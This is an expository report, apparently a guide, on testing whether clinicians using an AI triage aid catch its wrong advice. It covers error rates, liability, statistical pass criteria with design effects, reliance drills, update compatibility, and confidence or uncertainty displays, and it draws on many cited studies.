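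The mock ward also showed behaviour that a questionnaire would have missed. For half of the unsafe recommendations, the nurse tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors gave in and let an unsafe recommendation through. Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the doctors, showed that they looked at the AI's screen more often when its advice was unsafe, but didn't look more often at its explanations or at the patient's chart or monitor.

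An aid's real mistakes will often be subtler than an extreme dose. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first checked an AI's recommendations against the records of 6,928 patients. The AI improved on the original doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians its imperfect advice on six complex decisions. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas always following the AI would have given 31.8%. So they rejected or improved a good deal of bad advice, even though the errors weren't extreme. This comparison doesn't by itself show whether they did better than they would have without the AI.

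People's opinion of an AI can depend on how plausible its errors look. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI meant to detect people near railway tracks. They gave it about 95 out of 100 when it found everyone, about 70 when it missed people who were barely visible, and 56 when it missed people who were easy to see.

It is less clear that plausibility changes what people do. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults saw ten diagrams that an AI had tried to draw, with errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. They then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for success. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, not a significant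 difference.

Neither study measured whether people catch individual errors, which is what matters most in triage. The safest course is to use mistakes the aid has made on past patients. A simulated AI can present these real mistakes at times the tester chooses.

### The error-rate dilemma

A good aid makes few mistakes, so it is hard to study how people handle them. If an aid is wrong on 2% of cases and each participant sees 50 cases, participants will see an average of one error each. For the table, we assumed that errors occur at random and that nurses see a patient every five minutes.

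| Share of advice that is wrong | Average errors in 50 cases | Participants who see no error | Hours of testing for 20 errors per nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 36% | 83 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.5% | 17 |
| 30% | 15 | Almost none | 6 |

Testing each nurse for 83 hours is impractical, so researchers may need to make the aid wrong more often. But people who see frequent errors may become more careful than they would be at work. In the diagram experiment, the average bid fell from 27 cents to 24 and then 21 as the error rate participants had seen rose from 10% to 30% and then 50%. Someone who expected the AI to keep failing at the rate they had seen, and wanted only to maximise their winnings, would have cut their bid by more, from 45 cents to 25. But participants had to write their own instructions for the AI, so their bids may also reflect doubts about their own skill.

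Better evidence about rare events comes from a breast screening study that did not test AI advice. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half of the cases were cancers.

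The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. The false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory (27%) than in the clinic (20%), though this difference could be due to chance.

The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, so the frequency of cancer was not the only difference between the two settings. Whichever difference explains the results, a tester has the same worry. If nurses look for an aid's mistakes the way radiologists look for tumours, a nurse who accepts 12% of wrong recommendations in a test with many errors might accept 30% on the ward.

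There are several ways around the dilemma, none of them complete:

- **More people.** A hundred nurses who each see 50 patients will together meet about 100 errors at a 2% rate. That is enough for a fair estimate of how often nurses in general accept wrong advice, but it reveals almost nothing about any one of them.
- **A long good run before the first error.** The tester can save the error for late in the session and analyse each nurse's response to it separately, before it has made them wary. The run has to be long enough. An aid that is wrong 10% of the time has a 35% chance of getting its first ten recommendations right, so ten right answers are weak evidence of a better one. Thirty in a row would happen only 4% of the time.
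- **Cases hidden in real work.** Evans and colleagues suggest using their method routinely for quality checks. They invented names and records for the extra cases, got the radiologists' consent beforehand, and revealed that a case was planted only if someone tried to file an abnormal final report. This suits a queue of scans or written referrals. It is harder at a triage desk, where the nurse expects a patient to be standing there, and nobody should attach deliberately wrong advice to a real patient.
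- **Several error rates.** Different groups could work with aids that are wrong on 5%, 15% and 30% of patients. If nurses accept wrong advice more often as errors get rarer, the result from the 30% group is too optimistic for a better aid.
- **Comparisons instead of absolute rates.** *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a 2026 study with an unusually high share of cancers, warns that this may have made its readers more vigilant. Since every arm had the same share, its comparisons between ways of using the AI should still hold.

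That screening study also reweighted its results to match the share of cancers in ordinary screening. Reweighting can change results a great deal. If an intensive care AI gave unsafe advice 2% of the time and doctors responded as they did in the mock ward, they would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000, along with 284 of the 980 safe ones. About 94% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. But reweighting corrects only the mix of cases, not the added suspicion doctors had because a third of the advice they saw was unsafe.

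The dilemma is milder for the triage aid because it starts with a 10% error rate, so a nurse will see about five errors in the first four hours, before the planned change. The tester should not add more errors, because the nurses would then already distrust the aid when it changed, and the test would no longer show how people react when a good system gets worse.

### Liability when a clinician overrules the AI

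Mistakes in a laboratory usually have no consequences. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which reports face-matching experiments, suggests that participants may agree with an AI more readily because they have little reason to scrutinise it. But professionals have to worry about being blamed, and some kinds of mistake bring more blame than others.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two imaginary lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. The radiologist missed the problem in every version. The versions differed in whether an AI had also read the scan, what it had found, and whether jurors learned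 how often it was wrong.

| Missed brain bleed | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its "no bleed" results were wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed and the radiologist did not | 73% |

Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that in the chest case, where the patient died of lung cancer, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. According to the same article, jurors who knew the AI's error rate were more lenient towards radiologists who had overruled it.

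A radiologist who wrongly dismisses an AI's warning faces a much greater risk of losing in court than one who missed the same problem without an AI. A radiologist who wrongly accepts a warning may order an unnecessary scan, which is far less likely to lead to a lawsuit. Radiologists therefore have an incentive to accept even doubtful warnings. Bernstein worries that doctors will order more follow-up scans and exams to protect themselves.

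The experiment measured what jurors would do but did not test whether doctors change their behaviour in response. Its imaginary cases also left out lawyers, expert witnesses and most of a trial. Some evidence suggests that doctors do think about legal liability. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), physicians regarded their own clinical judgment as the best protection for patients and themselves, but worried that they and their colleagues might default to the AI in a busy hospital.

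In triage, the same incentive would make nurses more likely to accept "see now", whether it was right or wrong. Its effect on "can wait" is less certain, because nurses might feel protected by the aid's advice and accept it, or might send the patient through anyway to be safe. A test without any threat of blame could therefore overestimate how often nurses reject wrong "see now" advice, and could either overestimate or underestimate how often they accept "can wait". This is another reason to score the two recommendations separately.

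A tester can copy the paperwork that makes it possible to blame a nurse, though not the threat of a lawsuit. If the hospital's software will store the aid's recommendation in the patient's file and prompt nurses for a written reason whenever they overrule it, the test version should do the same with its fictional files. Half the nurses could use a version without the stored record, to show how much the record affects their decisions.

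The legal pressure may also change. Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. If such a law passes, or a hospital starts giving staff the aid's error rates to cite in their defence, nurses may become more willing to overrule the aid than they were during the test.

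## Deciding whether the system passes

Before the first test session, the hospital should settle how it will use the nurses' decisions to judge whether the system passes, because people who already know the results can usually find an analysis that gives the answer they want.

### Setting the two limits

The triage requirement limits both how much wrong advice nurses accept and how much right advice they reject. Medical researchers face a similar problem with diagnostic tests. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of ill people it detects, and its *specificity* is the share of healthy people it clears. Counting more results as positive raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. In *Targeted test evaluation*, Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019) therefore recommend setting a minimum for each, based on what happens to patients after each kind of mistake.

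They describe how Cohen and colleagues did this for rules that help doctors decide which children with sore throats need antibiotics. About 35 in 100 of these children have a bacterial infection that needs treatment, but doctors were prescribing antibiotics to at least 60. Experts wanted a rule to catch at least 80–90% of the infections. For every 100 children, a rule that catches 85% leads to about 30 prescriptions for those with infections. If the aim is to prescribe to no more than 40 children, that leaves 10 prescriptions for the 65 who don't need antibiotics, so the rule must correctly identify about 85% of those 65 as not needing them.

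The same reasoning applies to triage. Suppose that after the aid gets worse, it wrongly recommends "can wait" for 40 of every 100 patients over 75. It correctly recommends "can wait" for another 40 and "see now" for the remaining 20. A second nurse who re-checks the waiting room can find nine missed emergencies in time, and the doctors can fit in six unnecessary urgent assessments. The hospital reserves one of those nine for patients whom a nurse keeps waiting despite a "see now" recommendation.

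| Nurse's error | Recommendations where it could happen | Errors the department can absorb | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a wrong "can wait" | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Rejects a right "can wait" | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| Rejects a right "see now" | 20 | 1 | 5% |

The original requirement's 30% limit would allow 12 missed emergencies, while the new 20% limit allows eight. The new limit also happens to match the error rate on these patients of a nurse who works without the aid and is right on 80% of patients overall, if the nurse's mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. Such nurses therefore do no worse on these patients with the aid than without it if they meet the new limit.

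Nurses may be unable to meet a limit set this way. If so, the hospital should improve the aid, the staffing or the re-checks, because relaxing the limit would not help the patients.

A single total that weights each error by its seriousness depends too much on how often the aid is wrong, although it would be simpler. Suppose a missed emergency counts as ten points and the hospital allows 50 points per 100 patients. Nurses who accept every recommendation would score 40 and pass with an aid that wrongly labels 4% of patients "can wait". If the aid made that error for 40% of patients, the same nurses would score 400 and fail, although their behaviour hadn't changed.

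### The worst planned condition

The system should have to meet the limits separately in every condition the hospital has planned for, so that failing in one condition means failing the test. Suppose nurses accept 12% of wrong recommendations in three conditions and 40% in a fourth, when the department is busy and the aid has become less reliable. If each condition has the same number of wrong recommendations, the average is 19%, which would meet a 20% limit even though nurses accept twice that share in the situation the test was meant to examine.

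The two limits may have different worst conditions. Nurses might accept wrong advice most often just after an unannounced decline in reliability, and reject correct advice most often after the vendor has fixed the fault.

Requiring a pass in every condition increases the chance of rejecting a good system, without increasing the chance of approving a bad one. If nurses have a 90% chance of meeting each of four limits, and the results are independent, they have a 66% chance of meeting all four. The hospital should therefore choose a few conditions that it expects to occur and test each with enough people.

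The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives similar advice to makers of software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images. Its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends fixing the outcome measures before the study starts and writing a protocol that states the criteria for success, justifies the number of clinicians and cases, and explains what the researchers will do if their statistical assumptions fail. In a triage study, the protocol should also specify the adjustment period and the reasons for excluding a nurse's data.

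Researchers often skip this step. Korevaar and colleagues cite a review of 126 diagnostic accuracy studies, of which only 12% reported a statistical test related to their aims and 11% justified their sample size. Leaving the choice of analysis open makes a false pass more likely. If the true rate of accepting wrong advice is exactly 20%, the upper end of a 95% interval will fall below 20% about 2.5% of the time. A tester who tries five independent analyses and reports the best raises that chance to about 12%.

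The triage test departs from the FDA's guidance on one point. The guidance permits a "stress test", by which it means a study with unusually difficult cases, but advises against choosing cases by how the software performs on them. The triage test does this when it includes extra patients for whom the aid is wrong. This would be a serious flaw in a study of whether the aid improves overall accuracy. It matters less in a study of how nurses respond to wrong advice, provided that the tester reports results for right and wrong advice separately and doesn't present the combined accuracy as what the hospital should expect.

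### Sixty clinicians and ten wrong recommendations

A result below the limit could be due to chance, so it isn't enough for a pass. Korevaar and colleagues require the whole confidence interval to meet the minimum. In the sore-throat study, one rule's measured results met both 85% minimums, but its confidence intervals extended below them, so Cohen and colleagues did not accept it.

In an invented example, 60 clinicians use an aid under stress after its reliability has dropped. Each sees ten wrong recommendations, and together they accept 96 of the 600, or 16%. The system passes only if the upper end of the 95% interval for this rate is below 20%.

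If all 600 decisions are independent, the standard error is √(0.16 × 0.84 ÷ 600), or about 1.5 percentage points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 16%, from 13.1% to 18.9%, so the system passes.

But decisions by the same person aren't independent. A clinician who accepts one wrong recommendation is more likely than a sceptical colleague to accept the next, so we learn less from ten decisions by one person than from one decision by each of ten people. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found wide variation in how readily people defer to AI advice. Ignoring this kind of grouping generally makes confidence intervals too narrow, as Littenberg and MacLean explain in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* (2006).

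The *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, measures how alike the decisions within each cluster are, where a cluster is one clinician's decisions. It is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between clinicians. If ρ is 0, knowing who made a decision doesn't help predict it. If ρ is 1, each clinician accepts either all of the wrong advice or none of it, and the test has only 60 useful observations, one per clinician.

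*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, called the *design effect*, for groups of *m* observations:

Design effect = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

With ρ = 0.2 and ten decisions each, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8. The 600 decisions therefore carry about as much information as 600 ÷ 2.8 = 214 independent ones. The standard error rises to 2.5 points and the interval widens to between 11.1% and 20.9%, so the system fails.

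| Correlation within each clinician (ρ) | Effective number of decisions | 95% interval | Result | Clinicians needed to pass at 16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 13.1–18.9% | Pass | 33 |
| 0.05 | 414 | 12.5–19.5% | Pass | 47 |
| 0.1 | 316 | 12.0–20.04% | Fail | 62 |
| 0.2 | 214 | 11.1–20.9% | Fail | 91 |
| 0.3 | 162 | 10.4–21.6% | Fail | 120 |

The figure of 91 clinicians assumes that they also accept exactly 16%. If 16% is the true rate, about half of tests with 91 clinicians would give a slightly higher result and fail. A hospital that wants an 80% chance of passing would need about 185 clinicians.

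Giving each clinician more cases wouldn't solve the problem. With ρ = 0.2, even an unlimited number of decisions by one person is worth only 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 independent decisions. Sixty clinicians can therefore provide at most 300, and passing at 16% takes about 323.

The result depends on ρ, which the tester has to estimate from a pilot or from the test itself. In Littenberg and MacLean's survey of diabetes patients in 73 medical practices, the median correlation within practices was only about 0.02 across 112 measures, but the correlation was 0.29 for whether patients had an up-to-date kidney blood test, which depends heavily on the practice's habits. Accepting advice may be a habit too, so 0.2 is a reasonable assumption for the example, but it does not replace an estimate from real data.

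Standard software can directly account for the correlation among each participant's decisions. For example, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses a regression method that groups decisions by participant. The regression relates people's confidence in their first answer to whether they then adopted the AI's answer. The adoption rate fell from 82% at the lowest confidence level to 36% at the highest.

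The choice of cases also creates uncertainty. If all 60 clinicians see the same ten wrong recommendations, the result may reflect those ten patients more than the aid's errors in general. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* reports an apparent benefit from combining people and AI that did not extend beyond the questions in the study. The FDA guidance recommends intervals that allow for differences between cases as well as between clinicians. The tester can reduce this uncertainty by drawing each clinician's cases from a large pool.

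An interval of 11.1% to 20.9% means that the test was too small to rule out that the clinicians accept too much wrong advice, although it doesn't prove that they do. The hospital should still withhold the pass, because the purpose of the test is to show that the system is safe enough to use. It can recruit more people, but only under a rule it wrote beforehand, because adding clinicians until the interval happens to fall below 20% is another way to get a false pass.

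Even a clear pass would show only that clinicians meet the limit on average. If the average rate of accepting wrong advice is 16%, ρ = 0.2 and individual rates follow a beta distribution, which is plausible, about 18 of the 60 clinicians would accept more than 20% of wrong advice in the long run, and about three would accept more than half. Ten cases each are too few to identify those three reliably. A hospital that wants every clinician to meet the limit needs a different test with many more cases per person.

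### Misreading the result

A high rate of accepting wrong advice may reflect how difficult people find the cases rather than harm from the AI. In the trip-planning study that Liu reanalysed, most of the apparent effect of complexity was present before the AI gave any advice. Accounting for people's first answers reduced the test statistic for that effect from χ² = 14.02 (p < 0.001) to χ² = 4.26 (p = 0.119). However, with about 43 people in each condition, the study could have missed a modest effect.

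In the 60-clinician example, the tester should therefore check what the clinicians had answered before they saw the advice in each of the 96 acceptances. If the advice matched the clinician's first answer in 80 of them, it overturned a right answer only 16 times. If it matched in 20, it overturned a right answer 76 times. The result against the limit is the same in both cases, because the patients face the same risk, but the remedies differ. In the first case, the clinicians need more skill or a second opinion. In the second, the hospital should look at how the aid presents its advice and how the clinicians learned to use it.

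More accurate self-assessment also doesn't show that people use the AI better. In Liu's logical-reasoning reanalysis, the average self-assessment error fell from 1.67 to 1.14 after the tutorial among participants who had at first judged themselves inaccurately. Part of this drop may be regression to the mean, since people selected for a large error usually make a smaller one next time.

The tutorial's estimated effect on users' accuracy when the aid gave wrong advice was −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −8.9 to +6.0). A gain of a few points is possible, but there is no evidence of one. So even if a vendor shows that training improved users' self-assessment or their estimates of the aid's accuracy, the tester has to measure their decisions again to find out whether they will pass.

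General suspicion can also look like good judgment. In the art study, people who better preserved their accuracy after wrong advice tended to be less accurate when the AI was right (a correlation of −0.61).

Suppose clinicians switch to the aid's answer in 60% of disagreements when the aid is right and 40% when it is wrong. After the aid gets worse, those figures fall to 40% and 22%. The clinicians accept much less wrong advice, but only because they have become warier of the aid's advice in general. Their d′, the signal-detection measure of how well they tell right advice from wrong, is about 0.5 both times.

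That can be sensible when the aid has got worse and nothing about a case indicates whether its advice is right. The limit on rejecting correct advice determines whether the clinicians are too cautious. But the hospital shouldn't describe them as able to spot the aid's errors, because an equally wary group would reject a lot of correct advice if the aid recovered.

### When a pass expires

A pass is no longer valid once the mix of cases or the hospital's staff changes, or the vendor updates the aid. Razin and Alexander say testing AI is not "one and done", because systems drift, learn and acquire new uses.

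An update can cause problems even when it makes the AI more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which people and an AI called Marvin sorted objects into defective and not defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing if they chose to have the right answer computed instead. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting all its advice earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

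After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Players did better if the update only removed errors. But if Marvin also began to misjudge objects it used to get right, they did worse than players without an update, because what they had learned about Marvin no longer held. The game is artificial, and players learned the result of each decision immediately. Nurses who wait an hour for results would probably take longer to relearn an aid's weaknesses.

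Bansal and colleagues measure *compatibility* as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Suppose an update raises the triage aid's accuracy from 90% to 93%, with a compatibility of 95%. Out of 1,000 patients, the old version got 900 right, and the new version gets 45 of those wrong. These 45 make up nearly two-thirds of the new version's 70 errors. If many of the 45 patients are over 75 years old, the update could be dangerous for that group despite the higher overall accuracy.

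In six comparisons using data on reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. These updates were drastic, replacing models trained on 200 examples with models trained on 5,000, so a routine update would probably score higher. Developers can also train a new model with an extra penalty for new errors. Bansal and colleagues found that this could improve compatibility at first with little loss of accuracy, though very high compatibility required a larger loss.

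Users may not look for new errors after an update. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied people who corrected a simple game-playing agent and then judged whether the update had improved it. People tended to assume it had. They were better at recognising good and bad updates after watching the old and new versions side by side in a situation where the versions' scores differed most. A hospital could show nurses some patients for whom the two versions of the aid disagree. It should also tell them how common such patients are, because striking examples could make a small change look large.

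Regulators may not require a new review for every update. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that American manufacturers can agree with the FDA in advance on a plan for certain changes, then make those changes without a new submission. A hospital therefore can't assume that a vendor's update has triggered an outside review, and its contract should require the vendor to announce every change.

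Performance can also change without an update. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in patients, clinical practice, data and user behaviour among the causes. It says that tests on past data are not designed to predict how devices behave as conditions change, and asks what should trigger a closer assessment. For the triage aid, these triggers seem reasonable:

| Change | First check | Repeat the test with nurses if |
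|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the aid | Run both versions on the same past patients and count new errors in each age group | New errors exceed a number set beforehand in any group |
| New nurses arrive | Compare their experience and training with the requirement | They differ from the nurses who took the test |
| The mix of patients changes | Track the aid's accuracy and the number of patients in each group | Accuracy falls below the tested range, or a new group appears |
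| The department gets busier | Measure the time between patients | The pace exceeds the one in the test |

A small update that adds no errors shouldn't require a new test with another 60 clinicians. But small updates can add up, so the hospital should compare each new version with both the previous version and the one the nurses used in the test.

### Planted errors in daily use

Between full tests, the hospital can check whether staff still catch wrong advice. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose secretly adding mistakes to an AI's advice and recording whether users notice them. They compare this with the fake scam emails companies send their own employees.

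In the main example, doctors use an AI to draft replies to patients. As a drill, the AI includes a small but important medical error in about one draft in 1,000. If the doctor tries to send it, the software blocks the message and tells the doctor about the mistake. Doctors can suspend the drills when a reply is urgent. Afterwards, investigators check for harm and explain the exercise. Doctors who keep missing errors might take a course. If many doctors keep missing them, the organisation might have to change how it uses the AI or stop using it.

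Hunter and colleagues accept that live drills are too dangerous in some settings, such as the control of nuclear weapons. In triage, the hospital should plant only fictional patients among written referrals and remove each one as soon as the nurse has decided.

Planted errors are too rare for a hospital to learn much about any one doctor. A doctor who sends 50 AI-drafted replies a day would see about one a month. With 60 doctors, the hospital would get about 60 results a month, enough to notice a large change. Suppose doctors normally accept 16% of planted errors, and the hospital investigates if they accept at least 16 of the 60. It would raise a false alarm in about 2% of months. In any given month, it would have about a 75% chance of detecting a rise in the true rate to 30%, but only about a 25% chance of detecting a rise to 22%.

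A missed error doesn't prove over-reliance, because the doctor may not have known the right answer. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following advice on a problem the person would have solved better alone, and a drill can't establish that unless the doctor answers before seeing the AI's advice. The hospital should use errors that similar doctors reliably catch when they believe a colleague wrote the draft.

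Drills could also make staff trust the AI too little. Hunter and colleagues warn that staff may become anxious, reject good advice or switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. They suggest a trial with about 150 medical students to test whether drills reduce over-reliance and whether they hurt overall performance, but they don't report running it. Until someone does, a hospital that uses drills should also track how often staff reject advice that later proves right. If that rate rises above its limit, the drills may have invalidated the pass.

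## Using the test to compare designs

Suppose nurses fail the triage test and the vendor offers a new display for the aid. The hospital can compare the old and new displays by running the test again with two groups of nurses, one using each display. Both groups should see the same patients, arriving at the same busy pace, and the same scripted recommendations. The aid should get worse for patients over 75 at the same point in both groups. Liu likewise advises testers to hold the AI's failure constant when they compare interfaces. Otherwise, a display tested with milder errors would look better than it is.

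Each nurse should use only one display, chosen at random, because a nurse who learned with the old display that the aid fails older patients would still know it when using the new one. The pace should be the same for both displays, even if one takes longer to use, because nurses won't get extra time for it on a real shift.

This comparison takes more people than most hospitals have. Suppose nurses accept 30% of wrong recommendations with the old display and 20% with the new one. If each nurse sees ten wrong recommendations and the correlation among each nurse's responses is 0.2, as in the earlier example, the hospital needs about 80 nurses per display for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A vendor or a group of hospitals could more easily recruit that many.

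### Protection that costs too much

A display can protect nurses from wrong advice just by making them wary of all advice. In this invented example, the nurse alone is right on 80% of patients over 75, the aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, and the nurse's mistakes are unrelated to the aid's.

| Display | Switches to right advice | Switches to wrong advice | Correct per 100 before the drop | Correct per 100 after it |
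|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recommendation | 60% | 40% | 87.6 | 74.4 |
| Stern warning on every recommendation | 30% | 15% | 84.2 | 78.8 |
| Warning only where the aid is weak | 60% | 15% | 89.6 | 82.4 |

The stern warning reduces correct decisions by 3.4 per 100 patients while the aid works well and increases them by 4.4 per 100 after the aid gets worse. It therefore increases correct decisions overall only if the aid is in its worse state for more than about 44% of these patients. A tester who scored only decisions made after wrong advice would miss this and rate the two warnings as equally good.

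Real people showed a similar trade-off in the art study that Liu reanalysed. Participants whose final answers were more accurate when the advice was wrong tended to be less accurate when it was right (correlation −0.42). The correlation was weaker among the dermatology participants. These correlations compare people who used the same interface, so they don't prove that an interface that protects people better from wrong advice must reduce the benefit of good advice, but they are a good reason to check whether it does.

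### Overall accuracy, confidence and similar cases

The simplest display shows how often the AI is right overall. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) argues that clinicians should instead see how well the AI did on past cases like the current one. Drawing on a study of 272 people, the paper describes this information as especially valuable when the AI is confident but wrong.

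The original experiment supports a weaker conclusion. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) recruited American adults online, not clinicians. Participants saw facts about a Californian, such as age, education and working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000. After ten practice cases, they judged 40 more for a bonus and learned after each one whether they were right. The AI was wrong on eight of the 40.

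The researchers built the similar-case figure by training a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple questions, to predict when the AI would be wrong. Each final branch of the tree held a group of similar people, and the display showed the AI's accuracy for that group. The researchers also chose cases in which the confidence score and the similar-case figure always agreed. Both were high for half of the AI's errors and low for the other half.

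The last three columns below show estimates for a 37-year-old who got eight practice cases right, based on the published statistical models. Participants who saw neither figure judged the same cases.

| What participants saw | Average score | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice, figures high | Accepted wrong advice, figures low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Recommendation only | 79.0% | 93% | 85% | 61% |
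| Recommendation and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 95% | 88% | 69% |
| Recommendation and confidence | 82.5% | 97% | 94% | 49% |
| Recommendation and similar-case accuracy | 81.5% | 97% | 91% | 47% |

As Gurney and colleagues report, stating the AI's overall accuracy did not significantly improve scores. But showing a confidence score helped at least as much as showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases. People shown either one did significantly better than people without an AI, though the 2.5-point advantage of similar-case accuracy over a plain recommendation could easily be due to chance.

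The claim about confident errors is harder to defend. Compared with a plain recommendation, showing similar-case accuracy nearly doubled the odds that people would accept a confident error. Showing a confidence score nearly tripled them, but the difference between the two displays wasn't significant. Similar-case accuracy may therefore mislead people less than a confidence score, but on these cases both appear to do more harm than a plain recommendation.

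The overall benefit therefore depends on the share of the AI's errors that come with reassuring figures. By the table's estimates, a confidence score would increase acceptance of wrong advice if more than about 57% of errors had high scores. For similar-case accuracy, the threshold is about 69%. Behzad and colleagues set the share at 50%, but a hospital would need to measure it for its own aid.

A drop in reliability could push the share far above either threshold. If the triage aid gets worse for patients over 75, a figure calculated from last year's patients will still show 90% for them and reassure nurses about advice they should doubt. The test should calculate the figure as the real software would, including any delay before new results change it.

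### When confidence scores mislead

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues studied misleading confidence. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labeled as high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on ten of the 20 puzzles.

The label was helpful on eight puzzles, where it showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven, and the other five had medium confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice when the label was helpful, but by only two points when it was misleading.

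Misleading labels made people more likely both to accept wrong advice and to reject right advice. When people had the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, the ratio of switching to keeping their answer rose from 0.14 with helpful labels to 0.46 with misleading ones. A similar ratio for rejecting right advice rose from 0.54 to 6.29, so people mostly ignored right answers labelled as doubtful.

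These results show that people follow confidence labels, but the results exaggerate what good calibration can achieve. Fregosi and colleagues call a label calibrated if it matches whether the answer to that puzzle is correct. In the usual sense, even a perfectly calibrated model makes some confident errors. To give only helpful labels, a real aid would have to identify all its wrong answers in advance.

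Every participant also saw both kinds of label, on different puzzles and in a fixed order. Some of the gap could come from the puzzles, and people who had seen misleading labels may have paid less attention to the helpful ones. A fairer comparison would give two groups the same puzzles and AI answers, but only one group's labels would track the AI's accuracy. In the triage test, both groups' labels could track accuracy until the aid gets worse. One group's labels for older patients would then drop to "low", while the other's would stay at "high".

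### How much detail to show

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, often gives several facts and reasoning steps in one answer, and some may be less certain than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested how finely to show these differences in certainty. The 192 participants had degrees but no medical jobs. Each judged eight difficult medical questions with prepared answers, four right and four wrong, from GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly small model. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

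| Where the display showed uncertainty | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading uncertain words made people about six percentage points more likely to agree with the model, whether it was right or wrong. Half of the model's answers were wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out. If people behaved the same way with an aid that was right 90% of the time, the shading would add nearly five correct decisions per 100, compared with about one if the aid was right 60% of the time. A test that never changed the aid's reliability could therefore make the shading look much more useful than it would be after its reliability dropped.

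When people instead saw uncertainty for each reasoning step, they clicked on links for about 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty, and they searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the clear layout let people judge the answer without outside sources. That would be worrying in triage, because the model's uncertainty estimates can be wrong and a diagram can't replace the patient's history.

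The study can't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because the displays also differed in appearance and in how they measured confidence. The shading used the probability of each word as the model wrote it, while the other displays used the model's statements about how sure it was. The researchers chose these differences deliberately, because real systems differ in the same ways, so the results are better evidence about these three displays than about detail in general.

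More detail can help when it lets people check the AI's work. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An aid recommended one vehicle and showed a score for each. Half of the participants also saw which hazards the aid had counted and how much each had changed the score, so they could compare its calculation with the map. The aid was reliable on 65% of missions for some people and 90% for others.

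The extra detail made decisions faster and more accurate. It also stopped people with the less reliable aid from rejecting right advice more often, but it didn't stop people with the more reliable aid from accepting wrong advice more often. This is likely because people who rarely see errors check less, and a calculation helps only those who look at it. Nurses would also have seen few errors just before the triage aid gets worse. The experiment can't confirm this, because each person's aid stayed equally reliable throughout.

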